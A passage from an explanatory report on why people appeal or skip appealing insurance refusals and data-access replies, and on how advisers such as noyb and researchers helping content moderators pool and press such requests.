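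In every setting, some of the people who don't appeal must be accepting a correct decision. But if that were the main reason people don't appeal, more appeals would probably fail. Around 80% succeed, which suggests that people mostly appeal when they or their doctors are fairly sure of winning, and that many with reasonable but less certain cases don't try.

Effort and cost could explain that caution. KFF describes the appeals process as complicated and time-consuming, and a patient who needs treatment this week may not be able to wait for the result. The German customers faced similar but smaller obstacles in the long PDF and the certificate that cost money. Not knowing about a right is probably a bigger obstacle to access requests, which people have to think of making, than to appeals against a refusal that arrives by post.

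None of these sources tested what people understood and then recorded whether they appealed, so they don't show how much each reason contributes. An insurer could find out by randomly sending some patients a clearer letter, others a mostly pre-filled appeal form, and others an offer of telephone help. If the form increased appeals among wrongly refused patients much more than the letter did, effort would be a larger problem than poor understanding.

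### Advisers who read on someone's behalf

The person who uses an explanation is often not the person it is about. A doctor appealing for a patient can see from a refusal which test result or document the insurer wanted. Noyb brought the Austrian energy case, and German advice centres handled the complaints about SCHUFA.

In the legal survey, government agencies had evidence in all 34 of their finished cases, while people who used private lawyers or represented themselves had it in 23 of 32. Stewart notes that agencies know they need evidence and get it before they proceed. Agencies can also choose which cases to bring.

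Advisers can combine many people's replies. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* describes access requests on behalf of 2,440 people to CRIF, a credit agency operating in Austria. The combined replies showed that CRIF got its address data mainly from three publishers, which, according to noyb, are allowed to sell addresses only for marketing. One person could hardly have learned from a single reply that CRIF used these sources to cover nearly everyone in the country.

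An adviser can also help people judge whether a reply is complete and keep pressing when it isn't. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes researchers who helped content moderators request their data from former employers. Before sending a request, each worker wrote down what data they knew the employer had collected, so they could check the reply for gaps. One request form was connected to an email address that didn't accept replies, and the group sent up to three follow-up requests when a company withheld data.

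Help with writing a request may even change the explanation that a company sends. One of the German insurance customers expected the researchers' formal letter, which cited the law, to make the insurer put more effort into its answer. Nobody has tested this by sending companies the same request in formal and everyday language. If the customer was right, people who write without help receive worse explanations and then have to make sense of them on their own.
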